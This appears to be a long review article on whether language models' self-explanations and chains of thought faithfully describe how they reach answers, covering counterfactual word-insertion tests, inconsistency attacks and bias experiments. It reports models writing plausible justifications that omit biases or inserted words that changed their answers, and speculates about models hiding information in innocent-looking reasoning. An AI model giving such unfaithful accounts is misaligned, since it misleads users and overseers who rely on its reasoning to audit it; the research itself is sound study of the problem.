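# Are language models' explanations of themselves faithful? The open problems, from 2018 to 2026

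## What a natural-language explanation is, and why its faithfulness is hard to check

A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text, one word or word fragment at a time. It can answer a question and, if asked why, give reasons. A natural-language explanation, or NLE, is free text that gives reasons for a model's answer. When the same model writes both the answer and the reasons, the NLE is a self-explanation. Older methods of explaining a model's output mostly highlight the input words that mattered, or give each word a score. An NLE can also include background knowledge that isn't in the input, and people can read it without special training.

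An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. An explanation can sound right without being faithful. Since 2018, researchers have tried to define faithfulness, test for it, and build models whose explanations are more faithful.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel et al., 2026) illustrates most of the problem with a small invented case. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and has to choose the motive, either "to be helpful" or "to take credit". It picks "to be helpful" and explains that staying late looks generous. Nobody knows whether generosity had anything to do with the choice. Suppose the experimenter then inserts one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and the model switches to "to take credit". The two prompts differ only in that word, so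 the word caused the switch. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it, perhaps by pointing out that people who hide what they are doing often have something to gain. If the model still explains that staying late looks generous, its explanation does not reflect what changed its answer.

A controlled change like this is an intervention, and the altered prompt is a counterfactual. The experimenter records whether the answer changed (influence) and whether the new explanation contains the inserted word (mention). An explanation is unfaithful if it leaves out an inserted word that changed the answer or credits one that didn't. The method works without anyone having to find out why the model originally chose "to be helpful". But each trial checks only one factor, so when an explanation correctly mentions "secretly", the rest of it remains unverified.

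Jordan is a thought experiment, but Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) recorded both outcomes in a real model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*. The model had to judge whether a text makes a hypothesis true, rules it out or leaves it open. In one item, a teacher warns students about their behaviour in a museum, and the hypothesis is that the teacher wants the class to enjoy a field trip. The model was certain that the text left this open. When the researchers inserted "exultantly" before "enjoy", the model gave a 97.2% probability that the text ruled the hypothesis out, and its explanation mentioned the added word.

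In the other item, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. The model put 99.8% on "left open", explaining that he could be sweeping inside a building. When the building was described as "greyish", the model put 93.8% on the hypothesis being true, explaining that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, without mentioning the colour. Both explanations draw on the sweeping but reach different conclusions. The second answer is also correct according to the data set, so someone who saw only that answer and its explanation would have had no reason to be suspicious.

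### Which comes first, the answer or the explanation

An explanation can have caused an answer only if the model generated the explanation first. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes three orders of generation. In the predict-then-explain order, the model draws an answer *y* from the input *x*, with probability *p*(*y* | *x*), and then draws an explanation *z* given both, with probability *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*). An explanation that follows the answer is called a post-hoc explanation, and it cannot have caused the answer. It may still be accurate, because the same network processed the same input for both, so whatever influenced the answer can also influence the explanation.

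The explain-then-predict order reverses this. The model first generates the explanation *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*), then the answer *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*). Reasoning text that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. This text can influence the answer but doesn't have to, because the second step also conditions on the input *x*, and the model can answer from *x* alone.

A stricter design removes *x* from the second step, so a separate model receives only the explanation. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability methods, uses "explain-then-predict" only for designs of this kind and classes chain of thought separately, though other authors use the name for chain of thought itself. In the strict design, the second model's answer has to depend on the text, but why the first model wrote that text remains unknown. Researchers have described such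 pipelines as faithful by construction, which overstates what the design guarantees. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) also found that this design's explanations were worse guides to the correct answer than those of a single model that outputs answer and explanation together.

The remaining order Sun describes is joint generation, *p*(*z*, *y* | *x*). Sun notes that coupling the two outputs can make answers and explanations agree more often, but an explanation can agree with the answer and still misdescribe what produced it. The formula doesn't specify which comes first, but in practice a language model writes from left to right, so one precedes the other even in a joint output. The explanation's position again determines whether it could have played any part in the answer.

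### Plausibility, and two senses of faithfulness

Faithfulness is usually contrasted with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning, a definition they take from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). Plausibility therefore depends on the reader, while faithfulness depends only on the explanation and the model. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a layperson while a doctor spots the flaw in it.

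Faithfulness and plausibility are both different from correctness. A model can answer wrongly and accurately report the bad reasoning behind its answer, and that explanation would be valuable because it would expose the mistake. The danger is a convincing explanation that describes reasoning that did not happen. Agarwal and colleagues think current training favours such explanations. Developers tune models on human feedback, and people who compare two responses can judge how well an explanation reads but not whether it matches the model's computation.

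*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) separates two senses of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it names the factors that drove the answer, and causal faithfulness if the answer depends on the explanation's text. An explanation that precedes the answer can be faithful in both senses, but a post-hoc one can have only explanatory faithfulness.

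In Jordan's case, an explanation can have explanatory faithfulness without causal faithfulness, or the reverse. Suppose the model first answers "to take credit" and then explains that "secretly" suggests concealment. The explanation names the right factor, so it has explanatory faithfulness with respect to that word. It has no causal faithfulness, because deleting it would not change the answer. Now suppose the model reasons before answering. The word "secretly" causes it to write a paragraph about ambition and office politics that never refers to secrecy, and that paragraph leads it to answer "to take credit". Without the paragraph, it would answer "to be helpful". The paragraph is causally faithful because the answer depends on it, but a reader could not learn from it that the word "secretly" led to the answer.

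Siegel and colleagues point out a more exotic version of that second failure, in which a model comes to use words differently from humans, either through drift or because training pressure leads it to hide information in innocent-looking prose. The answer would then depend heavily on text that was uninformative when read in its ordinary sense. They also expect stronger models to solve more tasks without writing any reasoning down, so causal faithfulness would apply to fewer and fewer cases. For both reasons they want researchers to measure the two properties separately. That seems right, because a demonstration that a model "uses its reasoning" is easily mistaken for a demonstration that the reasoning is an honest account.

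### Why checking is hard

The most direct check would compare the explanation with the process it describes, but nobody has a readable record of that process. When a model's weights are public, researchers can print out every number in the computation, but the numbers are not labelled as reasons. When a model is proprietary, researchers often cannot see even the numbers. Independent knowledge of how the model reached its answer is called ground truth, and Agarwal and colleagues name its absence as the main obstacle to evaluation.

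Several data sets contain thousands of explanations written by people, but these cannot stand in for the facts about how a model reached its answer. Siegel and colleagues point out that a correct answer can have several good justifications, and that a model may have used none of them, relying instead on an accidental pattern in the data. Researchers also need to run separate experiments on each model because, as Cheah and colleagues stress, a word that flips one model's answer may be noise to another, and what influences even a single model's answers changes with training.

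*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations made of input excerpts, includes a deletion test. The test removes the words that supposedly support the answer from the input and runs the model again. If those words mattered, the model's confidence in its answer should fall. A reverse test keeps only those words and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Neither test can be applied to an NLE, because an NLE does not consist of pieces of the input. For example, if a model explains that people who conceal their help usually want something, no deletion from the question corresponds to that sentence.

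Researchers therefore alter the input and look for traces of the alteration in the explanation, as with "secretly". Herrewijnen and colleagues list several difficulties with this method. A model may give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. It may change its answer because of a missing comma, which no sensible explanation would cite. It may still assign a sentiment to a review after every word that carried sentiment has been removed, because it is drawing on what it learned in training. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the process under study may differfrom the one that would have run without the request. They conclude that existing tests of this type do not suit self-explanations. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because experimenters can estimate random variation and sensitivity to commas, by repeating runs and making changes that ought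 not to matter, and then allow for them. The difficulties do show that one changed answer in one run is weak evidence.

Faithfulness is also hard to check because explanations are short. A model's computation involves billions of numbers, so an explanation of a few dozen words must leave out nearly everything. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects on this basis to tests that count omissions, since a missing factor may show that an explanation is incomplete without showing that it is false. It proposes that an explanation is detailed enough if an outside observer could reproduce the model's answer from it, a property known as simulatability.

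The objection is stronger when many factors each contributed a little than when a single word reversed the answer, as in the example of the greyish building. Anyone who reads the explanation that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors can predict the model's answer, so the explanation is detailed enough by the proposed standard. But the same reader would wrongly predict that the answer stays the same when the word "greyish" is removed. Including more would not solve this, since an explanation that repeated the whole question would omit nothing and still not show which parts affected the answer. Some rule is needed for which omissions are acceptable, and the choice of rule affects how faithful a model appears.

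The last difficulty is that the model being tested also writes the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model generates its self-explanation by the same process as any other text, with no access to information about how it made the prediction, and that genuine introspection is therefore unlikely. If that is right, a self-explanation resembles an informed guess about what a system like this one would have done. This argument justifies low initial expectations more than it settles the question. The same network produces both the answer and the explanation, and experiments are needed to find out whether information about how it produced the answer reaches the explanation. Cheah and colleagues, for instance, trained two small models to mention influential words considerably more reliably than before. A further concern is that a model that produces fluent justifications for anything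 will also produce them for wrong answers, so readers can't use the quality of the prose to spot errors.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

Much of this would matter less if readers could tell good explanations from bad ones unaided. Most studies of readers have examined trust and reliance, and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) argues, with some justification, that few have measured the quality of readers' decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured it in three experiments that paid participants for correct answers.

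In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81, while their accuracy slipped to 48.8%. These averages pool written explanations with heat maps of the image, so the effect can't be attributed to the written explanations alone.

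The second experiment used the same kind of puzzle and compared groups of 20 people, each of which saw different information. The AI answered six of the ten puzzles correctly and four incorrectly. The relevant measure is error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a participant rejected in favour of the correct one. People who read explanations from a language model recovered from 16.2% of the errors (13 of 80), while people who instead saw the probability the AI assigned to each option recovered from 37.5% (30 of 80). This difference is only a reason for concern, because the test across all the groups with AI support was not statistically significant (p = .055). The comparison also mixes two systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for these puzzles, so the two groups faced different mistakes.

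On verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the pattern reversed. People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations recovered from 47.5% of its errors, against 35.0% for people who saw probabilities and 27.5% for people who saw only the answer. Those who read explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly overall, compared with 60% for the AI, and this time the differences between groups were significant. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations are better suited to verbal problems, but the model and the quality of the explanations changed along with the task, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

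None of the three experiments measured faithfulness, and the LSAT result shows that an explanation can help without being faithful. A reader can check an argument about an LSAT question without knowing how the model reached its answer. Checking the argument is not enough when the question is about the model itself. Someone who wants to know whether a system marked down a job applicant for their sex can't find out from a sound argument about the applicant's qualifications. Siegel and colleagues' proposal to scan explanations for signs of bias or deception is also meant to reveal something about the model, so it works only if the explanations are faithful.

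Readers' impressions are a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the model's reasoning traces lowest, finding them helpful in 56.5% of responses. They gave the highest ratings to post-hoc explanations that supported the answer but came from a completely independent process. The more an explanation convinced people that the answer was correct, the worse they became at noticing when the answer was wrong.

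Neither readers nor the models themselves can confirm that an explanation is faithful, so researchers have had to work on three questions at once: what exactly faithfulness is, whether anyone can measure it without ground truth, and whether it can be increased.

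## 2018 to 2022: from collecting explanations to defining faithfulness

### Learning to explain from human examples

To train a model to write explanations, researchers first needed examples written by people. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected them for a data set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise, a hypothesis and a label that marks whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). Researchers call the task of choosing the label natural language inference, and the greyish building is an example of it.

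About 6,300 online workers saw both sentences and the label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and wrote an explanation that used at least half of those words. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the premise and walks away empty-handed in the hypothesis. The worker explained the label "contradiction" by writing that holding a stick means using one's hands.

The workers were justifying labels that other people had chosen. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 data sets of explanations, warns that someone who doubts a label can only hypothesize or guess about it. Such explanations give reasons why a label could be right, which may not be the reasons anyone chose it.

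Camburu and colleagues trained networks in two orders. In the first, the network predicted a label and then wrote an explanation that began with it. Training minimised

*L* = α *L*(label) + (1 − α) *L*(explanation).

The first term penalises the network for giving a low probability to the correct label, and the second for giving a low probability to the words the worker wrote. The weight α, set at 0.6, balances the two. The network chose the correct label 84% of the time, as often as one trained without explanations. But when the researchers checked its explanations for the 80 items it had labelled correctly among the first 100, only 34.68% were correct.

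When the explanation came first, one network wrote it and a separate network chose the label from that text alone. Accuracy fell to about 82%, while the share of correct explanations rose to 49.8%, and to 64.27% when the first network had access to individual words of the two sentences as it wrote. Camburu and colleagues thought this justified more trust that correct labels came from the right reasons. However, they had checked the explanations only against the two sentences, which doesn't establish whether they accurately described the network.

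The training formula doesn't compare the explanation with the network's computation. A network reduces the second term by writing what a worker would have written, regardless of what led it to its label. In the first design, the explanation module received the correct label during training and the network's predicted label only afterwards, so it learned to explain labels that didn't come from the network. Imitating human reasons therefore teaches a network to write plausible explanations, and it can also teach human mistakes. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that in CoS-E, a similar collection for commonsense questions, the irrelevant explanation "rivers flow trough valleys" appears 529 times.

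One experiment gave some reason for optimism, because it showed that accidental patterns are much less useful for producing explanations than for predicting labels. A network that saw only the hypothesis still got 66 of 100 labels right, because certain words tend to appear with certain labels ("sleeping", for instance, appears mostly in contradictions). The same kind of network produced correct explanations for only about 7 of the 100. But a network that sees both sentences could still base its label on an accidental pattern and its explanation on the sentences.

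### Explanations that contradict each other

If a model's explanations contradict each other, something has gone wrong, and a researcher can find such contradictions without knowing how the model works. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for them in the best explain-then-predict model from e-SNLI.

The researchers first trained a second network to take a premise and an explanation and generate a hypothesis that might have produced that explanation. They then constructed statements that contradicted an explanation from the original model, either by deleting "not" or by moving the explanation's content into a sentence pattern typical of another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". The second network generated a hypothesis for each statement. Finally, the researchers gave the original model the old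 premise with the new hypothesis and checked whether it wrote one of the contradictory statements word for word.

The researchers started from 9,824 test items and found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, 540 of them distinct. They judged 82 of 100 sampled new hypotheses realistic, which leaves about 443 distinct pairs, or roughly 4.5% of the test items. One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. The model explained that snowboarding is done outside when the hypothesis was that he is outside in the snow. When the hypothesis was simply that he is outside, it explained that snowboarding is *not* done outside and answered "contradiction". Three attempts to find contradictions by hand had found none, so ordinary inspection would probably have missed them.

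When a model's explanations contradict each other, either at least one of them misdescribes the model's process or the process itself was faulty at least once, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that answers one question about a photograph "because there is a dog in the image" and another "because there is no dog in the image". If the model detected the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second, both explanations are faithful.

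In the snowboarding case, the model's label depends on its explanation alone, so the statement about snowboarding led to the answer "contradiction" and was causally faithful even though it was false. Consistent explanations would prove little either, since a model can give the same false account every time.

Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, later built a stronger attack that also uses antonyms and unrelated nouns from a knowledge base. Against a newer model, WT5-base, it succeeded on 12.88% of items, compared with 2.19% for the older attack. On commonsense questions, people preferred WT5-base's explanations to those of another model, CAGE, even though the attack drew inconsistent explanations from WT5-base more often (0.95% against 0.42%). Adding relevant facts to WT5-base's input lowered the attack's success rate only from 12.88% to 11.45%. Even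 a larger drop would not have shown that the explanations were more faithful, because explanations can become more accurate about the world without becoming more accurate about the model.

### What Jacovi and Goldberg separated

By 2020 researchers had many tests for explanations but did not agree on what they measured. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that much of the confusion came from mixing up faithfulness and plausibility. They described a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. In that situation, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

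It follows that people's ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Tests also should not rely on correct answers, because explanations of wrong answers should be faithful too. Researchers should test systems advertised as "inherently interpretable" as they would any other system.

Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out using people's performance as evidence of faithfulness, and they illustrate why with an invented system. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the system reached any of its answers.

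They then identify three assumptions behind the existing tests, without endorsing them. The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method is unfaithful when it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter applied this idea in 2019 to attention weights, which set how strongly a network draws on each word. They trained a model to copy another's predictions while using different weights. The same assumption supports tests of simulatability, in which an explanation is suspect if it leads an observer to a different answer from the model's. Hase and colleagues measured simulatability automatically in 2020. Yet the assumption fails even for simple software, since two sorting programs can produce the same list through different steps.

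The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. So if the input and the answer stay much the same, the explanation should too. Suppose an experimenter rewords the story about Jordan without changing its meaning, and the model still answers "to be helpful" but now cites friendship with the colleague instead of generosity. Under this assumption, at least one of the two explanations is unfaithful.

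The linearity assumption is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. ERASER's deletion test relies on this assumption. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe how it can fail when a review contains the word "great" twice and an explanation highlights only one occurrence. Deleting the highlighted occurrence may change nothing, even if the model had used it, because the model can use the other one instead.

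Researchers had mostly used these assumptions to find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive. An explanation is a simplified account, so it loses information, and they argued that it must therefore depart from the model's reasoning for some inputs, which means every method eventually fails a yes-or-no standard.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness, either by model and task or by region of the input. A method might be reliable for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar questions but not for another. The aim is to judge when a method is "sufficiently faithful" for a particular use.

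Jacovi and Goldberg's argument for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree proves less than they suggest, since an incomplete explanation need not be false. Their conclusion is still sensible, because a method can be accurate on most inputs and wrong on others. They left it to others to work out how to measure degrees of faithfulness.

### Do the label and the explanation come from the same process?

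In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Sarah Wiegreffe, Ana Marasović and Noah Smith looked for a minimum condition for faithfulness that researchers could check. They reasoned that an explanation can hardly be faithful if the part of the network that produces it is unrelated to the part that produces the label. A large network could learn to do both tasks well while sharing little between them. They trained T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model, on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E to output a label followed by an explanation.

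Their first test added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the label and the explanation are connected, both should withstand weak noise and both should break down under strong noise. The researchers counted how many labels changed, and scored explanations by how much they helped another model find the correct label:

quality = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone.

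On the first version of CoS-E, label accuracy fell most steeply as the noise variance rose from 15 to 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. In one example, the question was what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. At a variance of 10, the model still answered "have fun" and explained that eating a hamburger with friends is fun. At 20, it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

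The second test asked whether the same input words mattered to both outputs. For each word *x*ᵢ, the researchers calculated

*a*(*x*ᵢ) = ‖∇*l*‖₁,

where *l* is the score the network gives to an output, ∇*l* is the gradient of that score with respect to the numbers representing the word, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. A large result means that a tiny change to the word would change the score considerably. They masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most to the label, retrained the model, and measured the quality of its explanations. Quality suffered more than when they masked random words. Masking the words that mattered most to the explanation likewise hurt label accuracy more than random masking did. Both results held on all three data sets.

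The researchers describe these properties as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and even that may overstate what the tests show. Enough noise will ruin almost anything a network produces, so the answer and explanation failing together is weak evidence that they are closely connected. The second test is more specific, but "hamburger" and "friends" would matter both for answering the question and for inventing a justification for the answer. The quality score also relies on correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against. The researchers used them because the model's own answers became unintelligible under heavy noise. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, add that the thresholds for "similar" were loose and that the researchers did not test how much their design choices affected the result.

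### Whether the three assumptions survive in current models

In their July 2026 opinion paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three assumptions fail for large language models. They match each assumption with a difficulty from their list: variation between runs, sensitivity to wording, and reliance on stored knowledge. These difficulties undermine different tests, and averaging helps with some of them much more than with others.

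A model's output can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, where it should always choose the most probable next word. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, produced different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero. This makes the model assumption hard to apply, since the same model may make different predictions on the same input. It also weakens any test that relies on a single run.

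Repeated runs largely solve this problem. Let *p* be the probability of an answer to the original prompt and *p*′ its probability after an edit to the prompt. If an experimenter runs each prompt *S* times, the standard error of the estimated difference is

√([*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*′(1 − *p*′)] / *S*).

With 50 runs of each prompt and both probabilities near one half, the standard error of their difference is 0.10. That many runs can detect a shift from 50% to 80%, but not one from 50% to 55%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that technical variation matters mostly for words with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1, so borderline items need the most repetition. The model was highly confident about the greyish building both before and after the change, so that item is not borderline.

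Sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports models that answer a benchmark question correctly but fail on a paraphrase, and models that do the reverse. Explanations also vary with the prompt. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared how models deciding whether two records describe the same thing ranked the importance of the records' fields under different prompting strategies. Even for ChatGPT-5, the rank correlation averaged only about 0.6, where 1 means identical rankings.

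A missing comma that changes a model's answer may also change its reasoning, so it doesn't refute the prediction assumption. But experimenters choose inputs that look similar to people, and the model may process them quite differently. This undermines tests that demand stable explanations across paraphrases. It also weakens tests that insert a word, unless experimenters compare the effect with that of a meaningless edit. If the meaningless edit changes 10% of answers and inserting "secretly" changes 60%, most of the effect comes from the word.

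Averaging over paraphrases measures a model's overall behaviour and can miss changes in individual answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) detected no reliable shift in the average behaviour of four models across 262 reworded prompts, but individual answers could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses averages deliberately. It samples several responses to each question and pools the effects of similar concepts across a data set, assuming, for example, that gender has an effect of similar size throughout a set of questions about job applicants. It then compares each concept's effect with how often the explanations cite it.

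Averaging over many decisions can reveal that a model's explanations generally conceal the influence of gender, but it can't establish why the model rejected one particular applicant. If a comma decided that case, the average wouldn't show the comma's effect, even though a faithful explanation of the decision would have to mention it.

The third difficulty mainly affects deletion tests. Suppose a review calls a famous flop "terrible", and the model cites that word to explain its negative verdict. After an experimenter deletes the word, the model may recognise the film and give the same verdict from memory. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that one could read such a result as proof that the explanation was unfaithful. But the model may have relied on "terrible" when it was present, and on memory only after it was deleted. Averaging over many runs, or over many reviews of famous films, would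 not fix this because the same misleading result would recur.

Different interventions are needed, such as replacing the film's title with an invented one. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen and Lechtenbörger, 2026) goes further by training models on text with the names of people, places and other entities anonymised, which makes the models rely more on the text they are given. Deletion tests might work better on such models, but the results would not carry over to models trained in the usual way. Stored knowledge is less of a problem for tests that insert a word, because if the insertion changes the answer, stored knowledge alone did not determine it.

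### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Given these difficulties, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also judge self-explanations by their actionability, or how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They take the idea from *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* by Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), who apply it more broadly to research on how AI models work. Orgad, Barez and colleagues judge research by how precisely it specifies an action and how strong the experimental evidence is that the action is useful. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both.

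Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest three uses for self-explanations: putting technical explanations into plain language, supplying arguments to a human decision-maker, and presenting several viewpoints to a group. A medical system, for example, could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Researchers could then compare doctors with and without the explanations on accuracy, confidence, time and workload.

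They concede that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and describe actionability as a complement to faithfulness. This is in tension with their advice to treat self-explanations as arguments that are valuable for reasons other than showing how the model reached its conclusion. The two positions are compatible if only some actions require a faithful explanation. A doctor can check an argument about a diagnosis without knowing what produced it, as a reader can with an LSAT question, but auditing, which Herrewijnen and colleagues also list among the uses, requires a faithful explanation. An experiment on users' decisions can't replace a test of faithfulness for auditing, because Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, with its random words and punctuation marks, would pass the experiment.

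## 2023: the first tests find explanations that omit what changed the answer

### Inserting a word that changes the answer

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method behind the "secretly" and "greyish" examples in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. Their counterfactual test counts only insertions that change the answer, and the new explanation must then contain at least one of the inserted words. If *x* is the original input, *x*′ the altered one, *W* the set of inserted words and *e*′ the explanation of the new answer, the explanation is unfaithful when

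answer(*x*′) ≠ answer(*x*) and *W* ∩ *e*′ = ∅,

where the second condition means that *W* and *e*′ have no word in common.

In one item, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" because not all men are tall. When the hypothesis became "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is sensible because the man's suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

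Most insertions don't change the model's answer, so the researchers had to search for ones that did. They placed random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. They also trained a second network, an editor, to fill gaps in a sentence so that the sentence fits a given label, and gave it a label the model had not chosen. With both methods, they tried four candidates at each of four positions.

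Atanasova and colleagues used versions of T5-base, the small network that Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith had used, and the data sets e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE. In ComVE, the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense. They compared four designs, which differed in whether one network or two produced the answer and the explanation, and in whether the explanation was written for a particular label.

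Total unfaithfulness is the percentage of test items for which the explanation left out an insertion that had changed the answer. The percentage is of all items, including those whose answer never changed. For the worst design on each data set, it was 37.04% on e-SNLI, 51.90% on ComVE and 59.04% on CoS-E. On e-SNLI, at least one insertion changed the answer for 67.31% of items, and the explanation left out such an insertion for 55.03% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives the 37.04% total.

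One omission is enough for a question to count, so the score depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched. For that same e-SNLI model, random words alone gave 20.36%, the editor alone 27.39%, and the two together 37.04%. Atanasova and colleagues note that trying more candidates could raise the figure further. The 59.04% is therefore the share of questions for which the researchers found a small insertion that changed the answer and went unmentioned, not the share of the model's everyday explanations that are unfaithful.

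None of the four designs was consistently better than the others. Camburu and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that a separate network that explains first might deserve more trust, but that design had the worst score on CoS-E, while a single network that both explained and answered scored 51.06%.

### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

The same paper includes an input-reconstruction test. The experimenter builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and runs the model on it. If those reasons were sufficient for the original answer, the model should give that answer again.

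Explanations in e-SNLI tend to follow patterns such as "X is the same as Y", so the researchers made X the new premise and Y the new hypothesis. They kept only the items where both were sentences with a subject and a verb, which left between 39% and 45% of them. In one item, the premise is that people stand talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going into the work building. The model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. When given the new premise "People are talking" and the new hypothesis "They are having a chat", the model answered "entailment" and explained that one phrase rewords the other.

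Most likely, the first answer depended on the detail about the work building, which the explanation left out. But the reconstructed sentences are much shorter than the originals, and the model may treat short inputs differently.

For ComVE, the researchers replaced the sensible sentence with the model's explanation. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", a model correctly rejected the sentence about monkeys, explaining that monkeys have short necks. When it then had to choose between "Monkeys have short necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", it rejected its own explanation.

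Between 22.7% and 40.3% of ComVE explanations failed, depending on the design. On e-SNLI, 7.7% to 9.7% of all items failed, or about a fifth of those the researchers could reconstruct. They found no workable rules for CoS-E because its explanations are too varied, so this test is harder to apply to new tasks than the word-insertion test.

### Biases that the reasoning never mentions

Turpin and colleagues (2023) studied chains of thought from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both far larger than T5-base. They built a known bias into the prompt instead of searching for an influential word, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the bias.

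*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of bias used in the first tests. In the first, the prompt contained worked examples of multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the correct one was always (A). In the second, the user suggested an answer. The third relied on social stereotypes.

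For the first two biases, the researchers looked at questions where the bias pointed to a wrong option, so a drop in accuracy showed that the bias had changed answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and that the models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong options.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) repeated two of Turpin and colleagues' experiments on 1,200 questions from four data sets, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by 21.3 percentage points when the model reasoned first and by 16.6 points when it saw worked examples and answered directly, so reasoning did not protect against the suggestion. When the answer to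 every example was (A), accuracy with reasoning fell by only 1.2 points, compared with 4.7 in Turpin and colleagues' experiment, though the tasks and prompts differed too much for a close comparison.

According to Radhakrishnan and colleagues, both teams found that essentially none of the reasoning they scanned mentioned the bias. Chua and colleagues later studied a wider range of nine biases, reading 1,040 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and retrained versions of it that had followed a bias. The original GPT-3.5-Turbo mentioned a user's suggestion in 4% of cases and a misleading argument in the prompt also in 4%. It never mentioned most of the other biases.

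In one of their examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave opposite arguments depending on the prompt, and each seems plausible on its own. Without a bias in the prompt, it reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt favoured a different option, it argued that oil can break down and increase those nutrients.

For the stereotype experiment, Turpin and colleagues took ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence about each. One question, which *Walk the Talk?* reproduces, describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One asks for help with the measurements and the other double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say who is generally incompetent. A model that chooses based on a stereotype can cite one of these details as its reason instead.

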